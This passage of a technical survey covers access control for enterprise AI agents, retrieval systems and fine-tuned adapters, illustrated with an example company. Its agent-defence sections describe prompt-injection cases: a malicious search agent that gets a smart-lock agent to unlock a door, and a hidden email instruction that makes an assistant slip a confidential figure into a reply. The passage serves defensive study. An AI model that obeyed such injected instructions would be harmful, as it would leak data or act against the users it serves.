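Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces an agent's task performance vary widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, ran CaMeL and Progent on the same AgentDojo tasks. CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 legitimate tasks, while Progent let 24 attacks through and completed 59. CaMeL's low completion rate may be partly due to the test setup. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points out that the planning model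 has to write code to process a tool's output before seeing any of it, so it needs an exact description of the output format, which AgentDojo's tools lack by default.

| System | What it checks | Successful attacks on AgentDojo | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | the tool and arguments of each call | from 39.9% to 1.0% | from 79.4% to 76.3% |
| PCAS, now FORGE (less strict rules) | the events that led to the call | from 14.1% to 0.9% | from 83.7% to 62.5% |
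| SEAgent | labels along the path to the tool | from 39.1% to 0% | from 73.0% to 68.3% correct, on a different benchmark |
| CaMeL | a fixed plan, and the source and readers of each value | 0% in SecureClaw's run | 29.9% in the same run |

The rows don't give a fair ranking because the setups differ. For example, FORGE's starting figure is lower because its agent already repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence. The Progent and FORGE results are also for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 6.8% of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded without any defence, and Progent reduced this to 0.5%.

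For Ana's company, argument rules are the sensible place to start. They take little effort, and a proxy can enforce them without changes to the agent. Tracking the origin of data is worth the lost work for a few tools, such as refunds, where one wrong call is expensive. CaMeL would require the company to rebuild its agents.

### Agents with different rights

The rules become harder to apply when one agent passes work to another. Suppose the company replaces its shared assistant with an HR agent, which can read payroll, and a finance agent, which can issue refunds. Ana asks the HR agent for a refund, and it passes the request to the finance agent. If the gatekeeper checks only the finance agent's rights, it allows the refund even if Ana has no right to issue one, and the confused deputy problem recurs. Uppala explicitly excludes this case from what the proxy can prevent.

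Checking the permissions of both Ana and the finance agent stops her. This check fails if the user has permission but an agent in the chain between the user and the tool is malicious. Ji and colleagues built an example with a web search agent from an outside supplier. Whenever the user searched, the search agent asked the other agents to unlock the front door, and the smart lock agent did so. Marco might similarly use a malicious search agent that asks the finance agent for a refund. The check would pass because Marco and the finance agent are both allowed to issue refunds, and under the token exchange standard, the refund system ignores earlier agents in the chain when deciding on access.

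SEAgent blocks this because its rule forbids an untrusted agent from causing a call to a sensitive tool, even through any number of trusted agents. The rule also blocks useful work, such as a refund that depends on an exchange rate the search agent looked up.

Progent can apply one set of rules to a whole group of agents or separate rules to each agent. Shi and colleagues tested a single set on a coordinator and six specialised agents, and it prevented more than 95% of the attacks that had succeeded without it. A single set was reasonable because all seven agents worked for the same user. Agents that serve different departments, such as HR and finance, would need separate rules.

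A company can also require approval for each handover. Palumbo and colleagues tried this with a group of agents that search US drug labels for side effects. The rules allowed an agent to query the labels only if the user had the right role and the agent had obtained approval in the current session. Without enforcement, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs. When FORGE enforced the rules, they made none and all 15 answers were still correct, but the average run took 67 seconds instead of 59.

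The extra time came from agents requesting approval through a tool and trying again after FORGE blocked them. Blocking agents this way ensures that they follow the procedure, but it adds little protection if the approver agrees to everything. For a refund that Ana requests through two agents, the approver should be someone in finance who can see the amount, the order and Ana's name.

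## Enforcing document permissions in retrieved text and shared conversations

In a RAG application, Ana can receive text from a file she is not allowed to open, even if she never asked for that file. The gatekeeper therefore has to apply each document's access list (the people and groups who may read it) before the text reaches the model.

### How an access list gets into the search index

A typical system prepares and searches its documents like this:

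1. An indexer reads each document from its source, such as SharePoint, and copies its access list.
2. It splits the document into passages and computes a vector for each, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning.
3. It stores the vector, the text and the access list together in the index.
4. When Ana asks a question, the system computes a vector for the question and returns the closest passages that she may read.

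Developers can easily leave out the last condition because search engines rank passages by relevance, not permission. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) tested a system with 300 synthetic documents from finance, engineering and legal departments. Without a permission check, 98–100% of questions about another department's documents returned at least one forbidden passage. With the check, none did. None of 90 prompt injections got past the check, since it depends on the user's identity and the stored labels, not on the wording of the question.

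Microsoft's Azure AI Search service has a preview feature that works this way. According to Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search (preview)*, the application sends the user's token with the query. The service reads the user's identifier from the token, looks up their groups and filters the search to documents whose access lists include the user or any of their groups.

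If the service can't look up permissions, it returns an error and no results. Its early preview versions returned every document when an application logged in as itself but sent no user token. Since November 2025, such a query has returned only public documents.

### Before the search, after it, or in the answer

Suppose Ana is allowed to read a random fifth of the company's passages, and the application needs ten to answer her question. If the system filters by permission before searching, it can return the ten closest passages that she is allowed to read. If it retrieves the ten closest overall and then filters them, two remain on average, and about 11% of the time none do.

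Fetching more candidates helps. With 50, ten remain on average, but 44% of searches still end up with fewer. With 80, that falls to about 3%. These figures assume that permissions are random, which real ones aren't. Most of the closest passages for a question about parental leave will be open to HR, but Ana might not be allowed to read any of the 80 closest passages for a question about a supplier.

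| Where the system filters | Restricted text in the model's context | Passages the model can use |
|---|---|---|
| Before or during the search | no | ten that Ana may read |
| After the search, before the model | no | two on average |
| In the answer | yes | ten, about eight of them restricted |

OpenFGA, an open-source authorisation system, describes filtering after the search as the most common approach. This approach loses more results as the collection grows. Arceo and Narsing measured recall, the share of the right passages that a search finds, for the top five results. With filtering after the search, recall was perfect in a collection of 100 passages but fell to 0.002 in one of 50,000, which made the search almost useless, although the filter still let nothing forbidden through. They recommend a database that applies the filter during the search, which avoids this loss.

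*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies, cites a result by Namboothiri that filtering after the search exposes unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. That figure probably includes queries where the text reached any component before the filter, such as a re-ranking model, and not only those where it reached the answering model. A company should therefore filter before re-ranking, especially if an outside provider runs the re-ranker.

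Filtering after the search can also leak information indirectly. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) shows that in two widely used search engines, the relevance scores of visible documents can reveal information about hidden ones. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) reports a test of 1,000 queries in which a bug in an application's own filter leaked data in two queries, while a filter inside the database engine leaked none. Two leaks are too few to compare the designs in general, but a filter in the database covers every application that uses that database.

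### What early filtering costs

The permission check added only about 19 milliseconds in Arceo and Narsing's system, where the model took three to seven seconds to answer.

The company could build a separate index for each group, so that every search covers only passages the group may read, but it would have to store each passage once for every group that may read it. *HoneyBee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) measured the extra storage on Wikipedia text with 1,000 simulated users and 100 roles. One index per role took 3.5 to 7 times the storage of a single shared index, and one per combination of roles took up to 408 times as much.

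HoneyBee copies only some of the passages. When users could read 3.6% of the collection on average, it searched up to six times faster than a shared index whose results were filtered afterwards, and used 1.4 times the storage. When users could read 28.5%, even a full index for each role was hardly faster than the shared one. A company whose staff can each read a large part of the collection therefore gains little from separate indexes.

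### Why redacting the answer is weakest

A system can also give the model restricted text and then remove that text from its answer, but a paraphrase can get past such a filter, as it can when the model learned the restricted information in training. The model may also put a restricted figure in a tool call, such as one that sends an email, before the filter is applied to the answer.

Liu and colleagues tested four open models on 192 documents. Without protection, the models copied stretches of 20 tokens from protected text in 64.1% to 89.1% of cases. A filter that removed any run of eight matching words cut this to zero. But an attacker who asked three questions, adapting each to the earlier replies, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one model. The filter was designed to stop copying. One that detected facts might do better, but it would have to detect every way of expressing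 them.

The survey shows a similar difference. Attackers who adapted their questions recovered protected information in 38% of the studies that measured copied text, but only 4% of those that measured access to documents. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of access checks, because a study that only counts retrieved documents can't detect a leak in the answer.

Early filters are also less reliable when they must infer permissions from language. Liu and colleagues describe an AI filter that inferred what each role should see. It scored 0.89 on a measure that combines missed and mistaken blocks, while a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94. The gate in *Privacy Conductor* (2026) avoids this problem by applying only rules about roles and relationships, without reading the request text.

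### When the labels are wrong

The index holds a copy of each document's access list, and the copy can become outdated. Suppose an HR manager removes Ana from the readers of a redundancy plan at 9:00 and the indexer next runs at midnight. For 15 hours, the search can give her passages from a file she can no longer open in SharePoint. A fresh token doesn't help, because the error is in the index's copy of the access list.

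For SharePoint files, Microsoft offers both an indexed source, which copies permissions when it ingests the data, and a remote source, which follows SharePoint's own access rules. A company that needs its own index can filter by the copied permissions first, then check the few remaining passages against the current ones. The second check blocks users whose access has been withdrawn since the last indexing. Users who have just been granted access still have to wait for the index to update, but this delay doesn't expose any documents.

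During a long task, Ana might lose access to the plan after her agent reads it at 8:55 but before the agent finishes its report at 9:10. Whether she may have the report depends on when she needs permission. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) argues that the organisation should decide explicitly whether users need permission at the start of a task, at each access or at completion, and that it should be able to trace every result that came from a wrongful access.

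Some permissions are lost when files are copied into a search index. Microsoft's *Use an ADLS Gen2 indexer to ingest permission metadata* explains that Azure AI Search ignores attribute-based conditions from Azure's file storage. If a rule lets HR staff open a file only under certain conditions, the search may return it to them even when those conditions aren't met. Azure AI Search also supports only 32 access entries per file from that storage and 1,000 per file from SharePoint, and Microsoft warns that the service may not enforce permissions beyond those limits.

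Labels can also be lost when the indexer splits a document. A 40-page HR report might become 100 passages, each of which needs the report's access list. The gatekeeper should treat a passage without a label as restricted, so that an indexing error doesn't expose it to people who aren't allowed to read the document.

The vectors need protection as well. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that attackers can recover approximate text from a vector, and that access controls on the text do not prevent this. Deleting a document may not protect its text either. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which vectors marked as deleted stayed in the index, and attackers could partly reconstruct their text until the index was rebuilt.

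Filtering by document permissions doesn't help when the permissions themselves are too broad. If someone mistakenly shared a salary spreadsheet with the whole company years ago, few employees would have come across it in a folder, but a search for "director pay" finds it immediately. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore et al., 2025) cites a 2024 report that customers of Microsoft's Copilot assistant found it could let them read HR documents and chief executives' emails. A company should look for overshared files before connecting a model to them, for example by searching for sensitive terms from an ordinary employee's account.

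### Summaries and conversation memory

Text that the model writes can also contain restricted information. If the assistant summarises a leave case and saves the summary as a new file, that file needs its own access list.

Under the rules in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026; a different Liu from the survey's), each stored item carries a list of the people who may see it, and only people on all the source items' lists may see a summary of several items. For example, if HR and finance may read pay bands but only HR may read leave cases, only HR may read a summary of both. If the sources have no readers in common apart from the assistant's owner, the system can write separate summaries. It stores nothing if it can't establish where the content came from.

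Conversations need permission checks too. Suppose Ana asks the assistant about a leave case and then invites an engineer into the chat. Even if the search now excludes leave cases, the earlier messages in the model's context still contain one. Liu's rule is to check, before each call to the model, that everyone currently in the chat is allowed to see each stored item. The application must also hide the old messages from the engineer, who could otherwise scroll up and read them.

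In Liu's test with 10,000 synthetic conversation histories, 82% of the model's contexts contained forbidden items when memory had no audience check. With the check, none of 200,000 contexts did. The design guarantees that result as long as the system identifies everyone correctly. The 82% counts contexts that contained forbidden items, whether or not the model revealed them.

The check also made retrieval more useful. With it, the top five results contained 97.2% of the relevant items that the participants were entitled to, compared with 67.4% without it, when facts about other people crowded out the right ones. Giving each conversation a separate memory also prevented leaks but found only 74.0% of these items, because people couldn't use what they had legitimately learned in another chat.

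### Several people in one conversation

Bhatt and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, argue that checking the rights of the person who asks is not enough. Any content used in an interaction must be open to everyone involved. If R(p) is the set of documents that person p may read, then for a meeting of Ana, Marco from finance and an engineer, the assistant may use only:

```
R(Ana) ∩ R(Marco) ∩ R(engineer)
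```

The symbol ∩ means the intersection, the documents that belong to every set. With six documents, the result could look like this:

| Document | Ana | Marco | Engineer | Usable in the meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff handbook | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Hiring plan | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Pay bands | yes | yes | no | no |
| Leave cases | yes | no | no | no |
| Supplier contracts | no | yes | no | no |
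| Security report | no | no | yes | no |

Each of them is allowed to read at least three documents, but together they can use only two. If the engineer leaves the conversation, the pay bands become available again.

The principle covers everyone who will receive the output. For an email, that includes people in copy, and for a shared document, everyone who can open it. (Bhatt and colleagues apply the same principle to training data.)

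Their main argument for checking the recipient's rights is that it protects against prompt injection. Suppose an outsider sends Ana an email with a hidden instruction, and she asks the assistant to draft a reply. The assistant searches her files using her access rights, finds a confidential figure and includes it in the reply as a harmless-looking detail. Ana reads the draft, notices nothing and sends it. Checking the recipient's rights would stop this, but checking only Ana's wouldn't, because she is allowed to read the figure.

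Bhatt and colleagues contrast this with prompt sanitising, which tries to remove malicious instructions before the model reads them. A request for a revenue figure can have the same wording whether it comes from Ana's manager or from an attacker, so a sanitiser can only estimate which it is. An output filter has to recognise a disguised figure and usually has no information about what the recipient may read. Both therefore work only some of the time, and an attacker can keep trying, whereas an access check doesn't depend on recognising the attack.

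This argument is convincing, but an exception weakens the principle. When Ana reviews drafts, the assistant may ask for her consent to use a document that the recipient can't read. If she agrees because the document seems relevant, the hidden instruction can still work. The guarantee is firm only if the assistant leaves the document out, as Bhatt and colleagues require when it sends emails without review.

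Limiting an assistant to documents that everyone in a conversation can read makes it less useful. If three people could each read a random fifth of 10,000 documents, they would have only about 80 in common. The loss is much smaller if most of what they can read is open to the whole company. If 1,500 of each person's 2,000 documents were company-wide, the assistant could still use at least three-quarters of what any one of them can read. Outside recipients are the hardest case, since they can read almost nothing internal. An assistant that drafts replies to customers would have to use records that the company has explicitly cleared for each customer, or constantly ask for consent.

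In meetings, the company can reduce the loss by also letting each participant ask the assistant privately. Ana could then look up a leave case on her own screen, and the answer would stay out of the shared conversation.

### Text withheld and text already in the input

Early filtering can guarantee that the model's answers don't reveal what a withheld document says. Suppose two versions of the company are identical, except that a supplier contract Ana may not read sets payment terms of 60 days in one and 90 in the other. If the gatekeeper withholds the contract, the model receives the same input in both versions, so its possible answers and their probabilities are also the same. Ana therefore can't learn the payment terms from those answers, however she phrases her questions.

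For this to hold, the contract must not affect the input indirectly. If the system filters after the search, the contract may take one of the ten places from a passage that Ana could have read. Filtering first prevents that, although hidden documents can still slightly influence the ranking if the search engine calculates word statistics over the whole collection. The term also must not appear in any other document that Ana is allowed to read.

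Once the contract is in the context, the two inputs differ, and a later filter would have to remove every trace of that difference from the answer, including paraphrases, hints and the choice of an innocent-looking date. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) likewise concludes that permission rules can hardly constrain what a model generates after it has received the text.

Arceo and Narsing limit their own guarantee to the context, because a filter on retrieved documents can't withhold what the model learned in training.

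## Separating knowledge stored in the model's weights

Suppose Ana asks the HR-finance model whether the company's Leeds office is closing, and it answers that the office will close in March. She is allowed to see that answer if the model learned it from HR's redundancy plan, which she may read, but not if it learned it from a finance forecast, and the answer's wording is the same in both cases.

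An outside filter can't distinguish these cases, however much computing power it has. Suppose that in one version of the company only the redundancy plan mentions the closure, and in another only the forecast does. The two versions' models can give the same answer word for word, so a filter that has only the question, the answer and Ana's group must make the same decision in both cases, and it will be wrong in one of them.

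Model weights don't have access lists the way passages in a search index do. Each training record slightly changes many of the same weights, and nothing in the finished model links a weight back to a particular record. Bhatt and colleagues therefore consider data loss prevention tools, which search text for patterns such as account numbers, inadequate for fine-tuned models. A model can also leak information without having memorised any sentence. For example, a model trained on confidential pay policies may draft a job offer that follows them.

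A filter could instead block every answer that isn't supported by documents Ana is allowed to read, but it would also block much of the harmless general knowledge that makes the model useful.

Removing names and account numbers from the training data doesn't solve the problem either, because the plan to close an office is still there. Differential privacy adds noise during training to limit how much any single record can affect the result. With the privacy parameter ε set to 0.1, one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.11. But if 200 emails discuss the Leeds closure, the limit for all of them together is a factor of e^20, or about 485 million, which provides no protection. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that protecting such large groups of records would take so much noise that the model would be useless.

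The remaining options all separate the data before or during training.

### Admitting only users who may read everything

The simplest rule, which Bhatt and colleagues propose, is to give a fine-tuned model only to people who are allowed to read every document in its fine-tuning data. Controlling access to the model's endpoint is then enough. Neither Ana nor Marco could use the current HR-finance model under this rule, but a chief executive with access to both sets of records could.

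The company can also choose the users first and then train the model only on documents that all of them may read. If it has no particular users in mind, it has to balance training on more documents against letting more people use the model, since a model for the whole company can learn only from documents that are open to everyone.

Bhatt and colleagues draw the permissions as a graph, with users or groups on one side, documents on the other, and a line wherever a group may read a document. A safe model corresponds to a biclique, a set of groups and a set of documents in which every group has a line to every document. They look for the biclique with the most lines. Finding it exactly is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases. Their shortcut is to take each distinct access list as a candidate set of users, find all the documents those users may all read, and add any other group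 that may read every one of those documents.

Suppose the company has 300 documents that all three departments may read, 400 for HR and finance, 500 for HR alone, 600 for finance alone and 200 for engineering alone. The shortcut compares these candidates:

| Groups that may use the model | Documents it may learn from | Lines in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| HR, finance and engineering | 300 | 900 |
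| HR and finance | 700 | 1,400 |
| HR | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Finance | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| Engineering | 500 | 500 |

The model for HR and finance ranks first, but it excludes all the leave cases and supplier contracts, which were the reason for building it. The count also treats a department of ten people the same as one of a thousand. Bhatt and colleagues suggest adding weights for important users or documents as a later extension.

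In a conversation with several people, the same rule requires a model whose fine-tuning data all of them are allowed to read. If no such model exists, for example because Ana is writing to someone outside the company, the assistant has to use a general model that wasn't fine-tuned on the company's data.

### Clearance in Microsoft's Copilot Tuning

Microsoft offers a version of this approach in Copilot Tuning, which lets large customers fine-tune models on their own SharePoint files. According to Microsoft's setup instructions, the person who builds the model selects the content and the security groups, and the software checks that the groups have access to the content.

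Keeping the permissions correct afterwards is harder. According to Microsoft's administrator guide to the early-access preview, the service copies the selected files into a snapshot and records their access lists at the time of tuning. The snapshot doesn't change when the files do. If an HR manager later removes Ana's access to the redundancy plan, a search index would pick up the change at its next update, but the tuned model has already learned the plan. The company then has to remove Ana's access to the model or retrain it without the plan.

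The owner of a tuned agent can change who may use it at any time. The guide doesn't mention whether the software then repeats its check against the training documents, so a company should test this before relying on the rule. Data loss prevention and retention policies on the original files don't apply to the snapshot. The guide also contradicts itself on whether turning off tuning company-wide stops people from using existing agents, so an administrator trying to stop a leak should block or delete the agent. Deleting it also deletes the tuned model and snapshot.

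### A separate model for each group

Separate models for HR and finance keep the two sets of records apart, but each model has less to learn from.

*DOMBA* (Segal, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) measured this loss on two public datasets that stood in for company files. One had 22,742 reviews of 50 films, and the other had 10,829 recipes for ten kinds of dish. Each film or kind of dish counted as a separate access level, so a user might have the right to the pizza recipes but no others. The study compared separate models with a single model trained on everything, using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

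On new recipes of the kind it had learned, a separate model averaged a perplexity of 27.87, compared with 15.61 for the single model. On film reviews, the figures were 54.18 and 41.55. The pizza model had to learn how recipes are written from pizza recipes alone, although most of that knowledge is not secret.

The loss may be smaller with a recent model, which would need fewer examples to learn how a recipe or a company email looks. Segal and colleagues chose a 2018 model with 117 million weights, which had learned only from books, because a recent model would already know the films and recipes.

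### One adapter for each security domain

The company can use far fewer resources by training adapters instead of separate full models. It keeps one general model unchanged and trains a small adapter for each security domain, which is a body of data whose records all require the same credentials.

The most common kind of adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A model's weights form large tables of numbers, and LoRA multiplies two much smaller tables together and adds the result to a large one. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million weights. If one small table has 4,096 rows and 32 columns and the other has 32 rows and 4,096 columns, together they hold only 262,144 numbers, or 1.6% as many. Training changes only those numbers. If the server answers Ana without the finance adapter, it performs the same calculation as if the company had never trained on a finance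 record, so no wording of her question can extract one.

In a limited public beta for its coding assistant, GitHub hosted many customers' LoRA adapters in isolation from each other, and a proxy selected the right one for each developer.

A company employee may need several adapters, and the right one for a question may not be obvious. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) adds a retriever that compares the question with samples from each domain and ranks the adapters by how well they fit, excluding any the user isn't allowed to use. In the paper's example, a cardiologist and a hospital finance employee both ask what an average cardiac visit costs. The cardiologist gets an answer based on patient records, while the finance employee gets one based on payroll and supply costs.

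Fleshman and colleagues tested this with text from 21 websites, each as its own domain. They gave the model the first half of a document and measured its perplexity on the second half:

| Base model | Right adapter available | Right adapter forbidden | Two best adapters combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 4.2 | 16.1 | 14.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 3.1 | 68.0 | 588 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.4 | 15.2 | 19.5 |
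| Mistral 7B | 1.9 | 28.2 | 34.8 |

The difference between the first two columns shows that users without the right adapter lose most of its benefit. It doesn't measure leakage, because the model in the second column used a different website's adapter instead of the plain base model. The documents also came from the adapters' training data, so the low figures partly reflect memorisation.

The last column shows a risk for users with access to more than one domain. With all adapters available, the best two included the right one in 82–88% of cases. Yet for three of the four base models, combining two adapters gave worse predictions than withholding the right one.

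Separate adapters also make it easier to delete data. If a former employee has the right to have their records removed, the company has to retrain only the adapter trained on those records.

### Users with access to several domains

Some managers at Ana's company may read both HR and finance records. Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Permissioned LLMs*, compare three ways to serve such users, under the name PermLLM:

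| Method | What the company trains | What happens when a manager asks a question |
|---|---|---|
| Activate | one adapter per domain | the server switches on both adapters and averages their effects |
| Merge | one adapter per domain, which it then combines into one for each set of domains | the server loads the combined adapter |
| Union | a new adapter for each set of domains, on all the data in that set | the server loads the adapter for that set |

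Activate needs no extra training, but the adapters interfere with each other because each was trained separately. Jayaraman and colleagues found that performance collapsed beyond two domains. Merge performs better than Activate with three or more domains, but it still gets worse with each added domain. Union works best because it trains a single adapter on all the data together.

Union can require training many adapters, because n domains have up to 2^n combinations. Ten domains have 1,023 non-empty combinations, and the company would have to include each record in the training runs for 512 of them. Jayaraman and colleagues expect far fewer combinations in practice, because a company needs only those that some user has. Union is the obvious choice for a company like Ana's, which needs three adapters: one for HR, one for finance and one for managers with access to both.

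The formal guarantee concerns which weights the server uses. Let S be the set of domains that a user may access. An answer is "relevant" to S if the server produced it using only the adapters for S and weights that don't depend on any domain. The mechanism is correct if every answer to every user is relevant to that user's S. If someone files a supplier contract among the HR records by mistake, the HR adapter can reveal it to Ana, and the mechanism is still correct under this definition.

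### How an auditor can test the separation

A correct design can still have a faulty implementation, for example if a bug leaves the last user's adapter switched on. Jayaraman and colleagues therefore describe an audit. For Ana's company it would go like this:

1. The auditor signs in as an HR user and asks a question based on the HR records.
2. The system checks the login and answers with the HR adapter.
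3. The auditor signs in as a finance user and asks the same question.
4. The system answers with the finance adapter.
5. The auditor scores both answers. The system passes if the HR user's score is better by at least a chosen threshold.

The two users must have no domains in common, since a shared domain would shrink the difference even in a correct system.

The Utility Gap Index (UGI) measures the difference in the quality of the answers. If U(A, B) is the quality of answers to questions about domain A when the adapter for domain B is active, then:

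```
gap(A, B) = | U(A, A) − U(A, B) |
UGI       = average gap over all ordered pairs A, B with no overlap
```

If the model answers 80% of HR questions correctly with the HR adapter and 30% with the finance adapter, the gap is 0.5. A and B can also be sets of several domains.

The Domain Distinguishability Index (DDI) uses membership inference, an attack that tries to determine whether a model learned from a particular text. Models usually assign higher probabilities to texts they trained on. With the HR adapter active, the auditor takes records from both departments and tries to pick out the HR ones from the model's probabilities alone:

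```
DDI = average of m(A, B) over all ordered pairs A, B with no overlap
```

Here m(A, B) is the attack's success at separating A's training records from B's while A's adapter is active. One way to measure success is the AUC, the probability that the attack scores a randomly chosen record from A higher than one from B. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

Jayaraman and colleagues tested two models with 7 and 8 billion weights on four datasets of questions and news, with between 3 and 10 domains each. They added a fifth dataset, PubMedQA, for the NeurIPS conference. When users had one domain, all five attacks had an average AUC between 0.93 and 1.00 on the original four datasets. On a stricter measure, which allowed only 1% false alarms, the attacks identified between 45% and 100% of the records on average.

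The quality gaps were smaller. This table shows them for exact answers from Llama 3.1 8B when users had access to two domains:

| Dataset | Activate | Merge | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (hazardous science) | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| RCV1 (news) | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

Jayaraman and colleagues consider a gap above 0.2 on this measure enough to show that access control works. Only Union passes on all four datasets. But all three methods keep forbidden adapters out of the calculation equally well, so the low scores for Activate and Merge come from their adapters interfering with each other, not from leaks. If interference cuts the HR score in the earlier example from 80% to 35%, the gap falls from 0.5 to 0.05 even though no information has leaked.

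Jayaraman and colleagues prefer the DDI for this reason, but a high DDI doesn't rule out a leak. Suppose 1% of the finance records had slipped into the HR adapter's training data, and the attack couldn't distinguish them from HR records. Even if the attack separated all the others perfectly, the AUC would still be 0.995. A high DDI also shows that the adapter leaves strong traces of its training records, which privacy researchers consider a weakness.

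Adapters allow a more direct test. The company could load the base model and the finance adapter on a separate machine that has no HR adapter, ask this system and the deployed one the same questions, and compare the probabilities they assign to each token. The probabilities should match apart from small rounding differences. This test would catch an adapter left on by mistake, but not a contract filed in the wrong domain.

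### The gatekeeper selects the adapter

The weights contain nothing that identifies Ana. Jayaraman and colleagues assume an enclosing system that authenticates each user, works out which domains they may access and attaches a list of those domains to every question. The user must not be able to change the list.

PermLLM therefore depends on the gateway just as ordinary endpoint control does, and outdated tokens and missing user identities cause the same problems for both. Anyone who can copy the adapter files from the server can use them without going through the gateway.

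The gatekeeper can't sort a mixed model's sentences by source, so this method lets it control access reliably by choosing which adapter files to load. This requires the company to train the adapters itself and run the model somewhere it can switch them for each request.

### Two models that must agree

With separate adapters, Ana's model learns nothing from finance, so it misses some knowledge that isn't secret, such as how the company writes reports or what its abbreviations mean. Segal and colleagues designed DOMBA to keep this shared knowledge and suppress the secrets.

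The method uses two models, each trained on about half of the access levels. At each step, it combines their predictions so that a token is likely only if both models assign it a high probability. Both models have learned how a company report usually begins, so the method can still generate that opening. It is unlikely to reveal the payment terms in a supplier contract, because only one model has learned them.

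For Ana's company, the steps would be:

1. Put HR in one half and finance in the other, and train model 1 and model 2 on their halves.
2. For HR users, train a copy of model 2 further on the HR records. Both models have now learned HR's information, but only this copy of model 2 has learned finance's.
3. When Ana asks a question, run model 1 and the copy together and combine their probabilities for each token.

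To measure how strongly a model gives away a token, Segal and colleagues compare the probability it assigns to that token with the probability another model assigns, but the plain ratio can be misleading. In their example, model 1 gives four tokens, a, b, c and d, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and model 2 gives them 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. Dividing model 1's figures by model 2's gives 0.72, 10, 10 and 10, as though b, c and d were secrets of model 1. But token a is 97 times as likely as any other token under model 2 and only seven times as likely under model 1, so it makes more sense to treat token a as a secret of model 2.

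They correct for this with the typical probability ratio, the geometric mean of the ratios over all n tokens (their product, to the power of 1/n):

```
typical ratio = (0.72 × 10 × 10 × 10)^(1/4) = 5.18

exposure of a token by model 1 over model 2
              = (p1 / p2) / typical ratio
```

The exposures by model 1 over model 2 are then 0.14 for a and 1.93 for each of the others. The exposures by model 2 over model 1 are about 7.2 for a and 0.52 for each of the others, so a now stands out as model 2's secret.

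To combine the models, DOMBA first divides each model's probabilities by their own geometric mean. This gives 4.30 for a and 0.61 for each of the others in model 1, and 30.9 and 0.32 in model 2. It then applies a min-bounded average, which lies between the two values and is never more than a fixed multiple λ of the smaller one. The minimum has λ = 1, and the harmonic mean has λ = 2. An ordinary average doesn't qualify, because a large enough value can pull it above any fixed multiple of the smaller one. With the minimum, the results are 4.30 for a and 0.32 for each of the others, which become probabilities of 0.82 and 0.06 after rescaling. The exposure of a over model 1 falls from 7.2 to 1.64.

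The method is more effective against a rare secret. Suppose model 1 has no information about a supplier's payment terms and gives each of 10,000 tokens the same probability of 0.0001. Model 2 has learned the contract and gives "90" a probability of 0.9, with the rest spread evenly. An ordinary average would give "90" a probability of about 0.45, while DOMBA gives it about 0.0001.

Segal and colleagues prove a limit that holds for every token:

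```
exposure over either model ≤ λ × √(mean absolute exposure)
```

The mean absolute exposure is the geometric mean, over all tokens, of each token's exposure in whichever direction is larger. In the four-token example it is 2.68, and its square root is 1.64, which equals the exposure of a. Provably, no other way to combine two models can guarantee a limit below this square root. The limit is low when the models agree on most tokens.

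However, the limit applies to single tokens, and a secret may consist of several. If each of five tokens in a phrase has an exposure of 2, the whole phrase can have an exposure of about 32.

### What DOMBA achieved

On the film reviews and recipes, DOMBA avoided about nine-tenths of the loss from separate models. The table gives the results for recipes first and films second:

| Measure | One model trained on everything | Separate models | DOMBA |
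|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on permitted text (lower is better) | 15.61 / 41.55 | 27.87 / 54.18 | 16.85 / 42.48 |
| Success at inferring secrets (0.5 is guessing) | 0.81 / 0.83 | not tested | 0.54 / 0.62 |
| Memorisation of planted phrases (1 is none) | 14.47 / 28.03 | not tested | 2.88 / 2.44 |

The researchers didn't attack the separate models, which had never received the forbidden data. In the inference test, an attacker tried to distinguish a real secret, such as the name of an actor in a film, from a decoy. For the last row, the researchers planted a phrase of seven random words 30 times in each access level's data. A score of 28 means that only about one in 270 million seven-word phrases was more likely to appear in the model's output than the planted one. DOMBA scored 2.44, which means that almost a fifth of such phrases were more likely to appear.

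The highest exposure Segal and colleagues observed for DOMBA was 4.69, compared with 13 billion when they combined two models with an ordinary average.

This is good protection against accidental leaks, but 0.62 is still above the 0.5 of pure guessing. Jayaraman and colleagues reject probabilistic protection for access control, which is reasonable for salaries or supplier contracts. DOMBA also runs two models for every answer, and Segal and colleagues didn't test users with several access rights, such as the managers who may read both HR and finance records. DOMBA needs a gatekeeper too, to select the right pair of models for Ana.

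### Secrets that both models have learned

DOMBA works only if the two halves share no secrets. Suppose engineering is in the same half as HR, and an engineer's purchasing memo repeats the payment terms from a finance contract. Both models then learn the terms and assign "90" a high probability, so the combined model outputs it to Ana.

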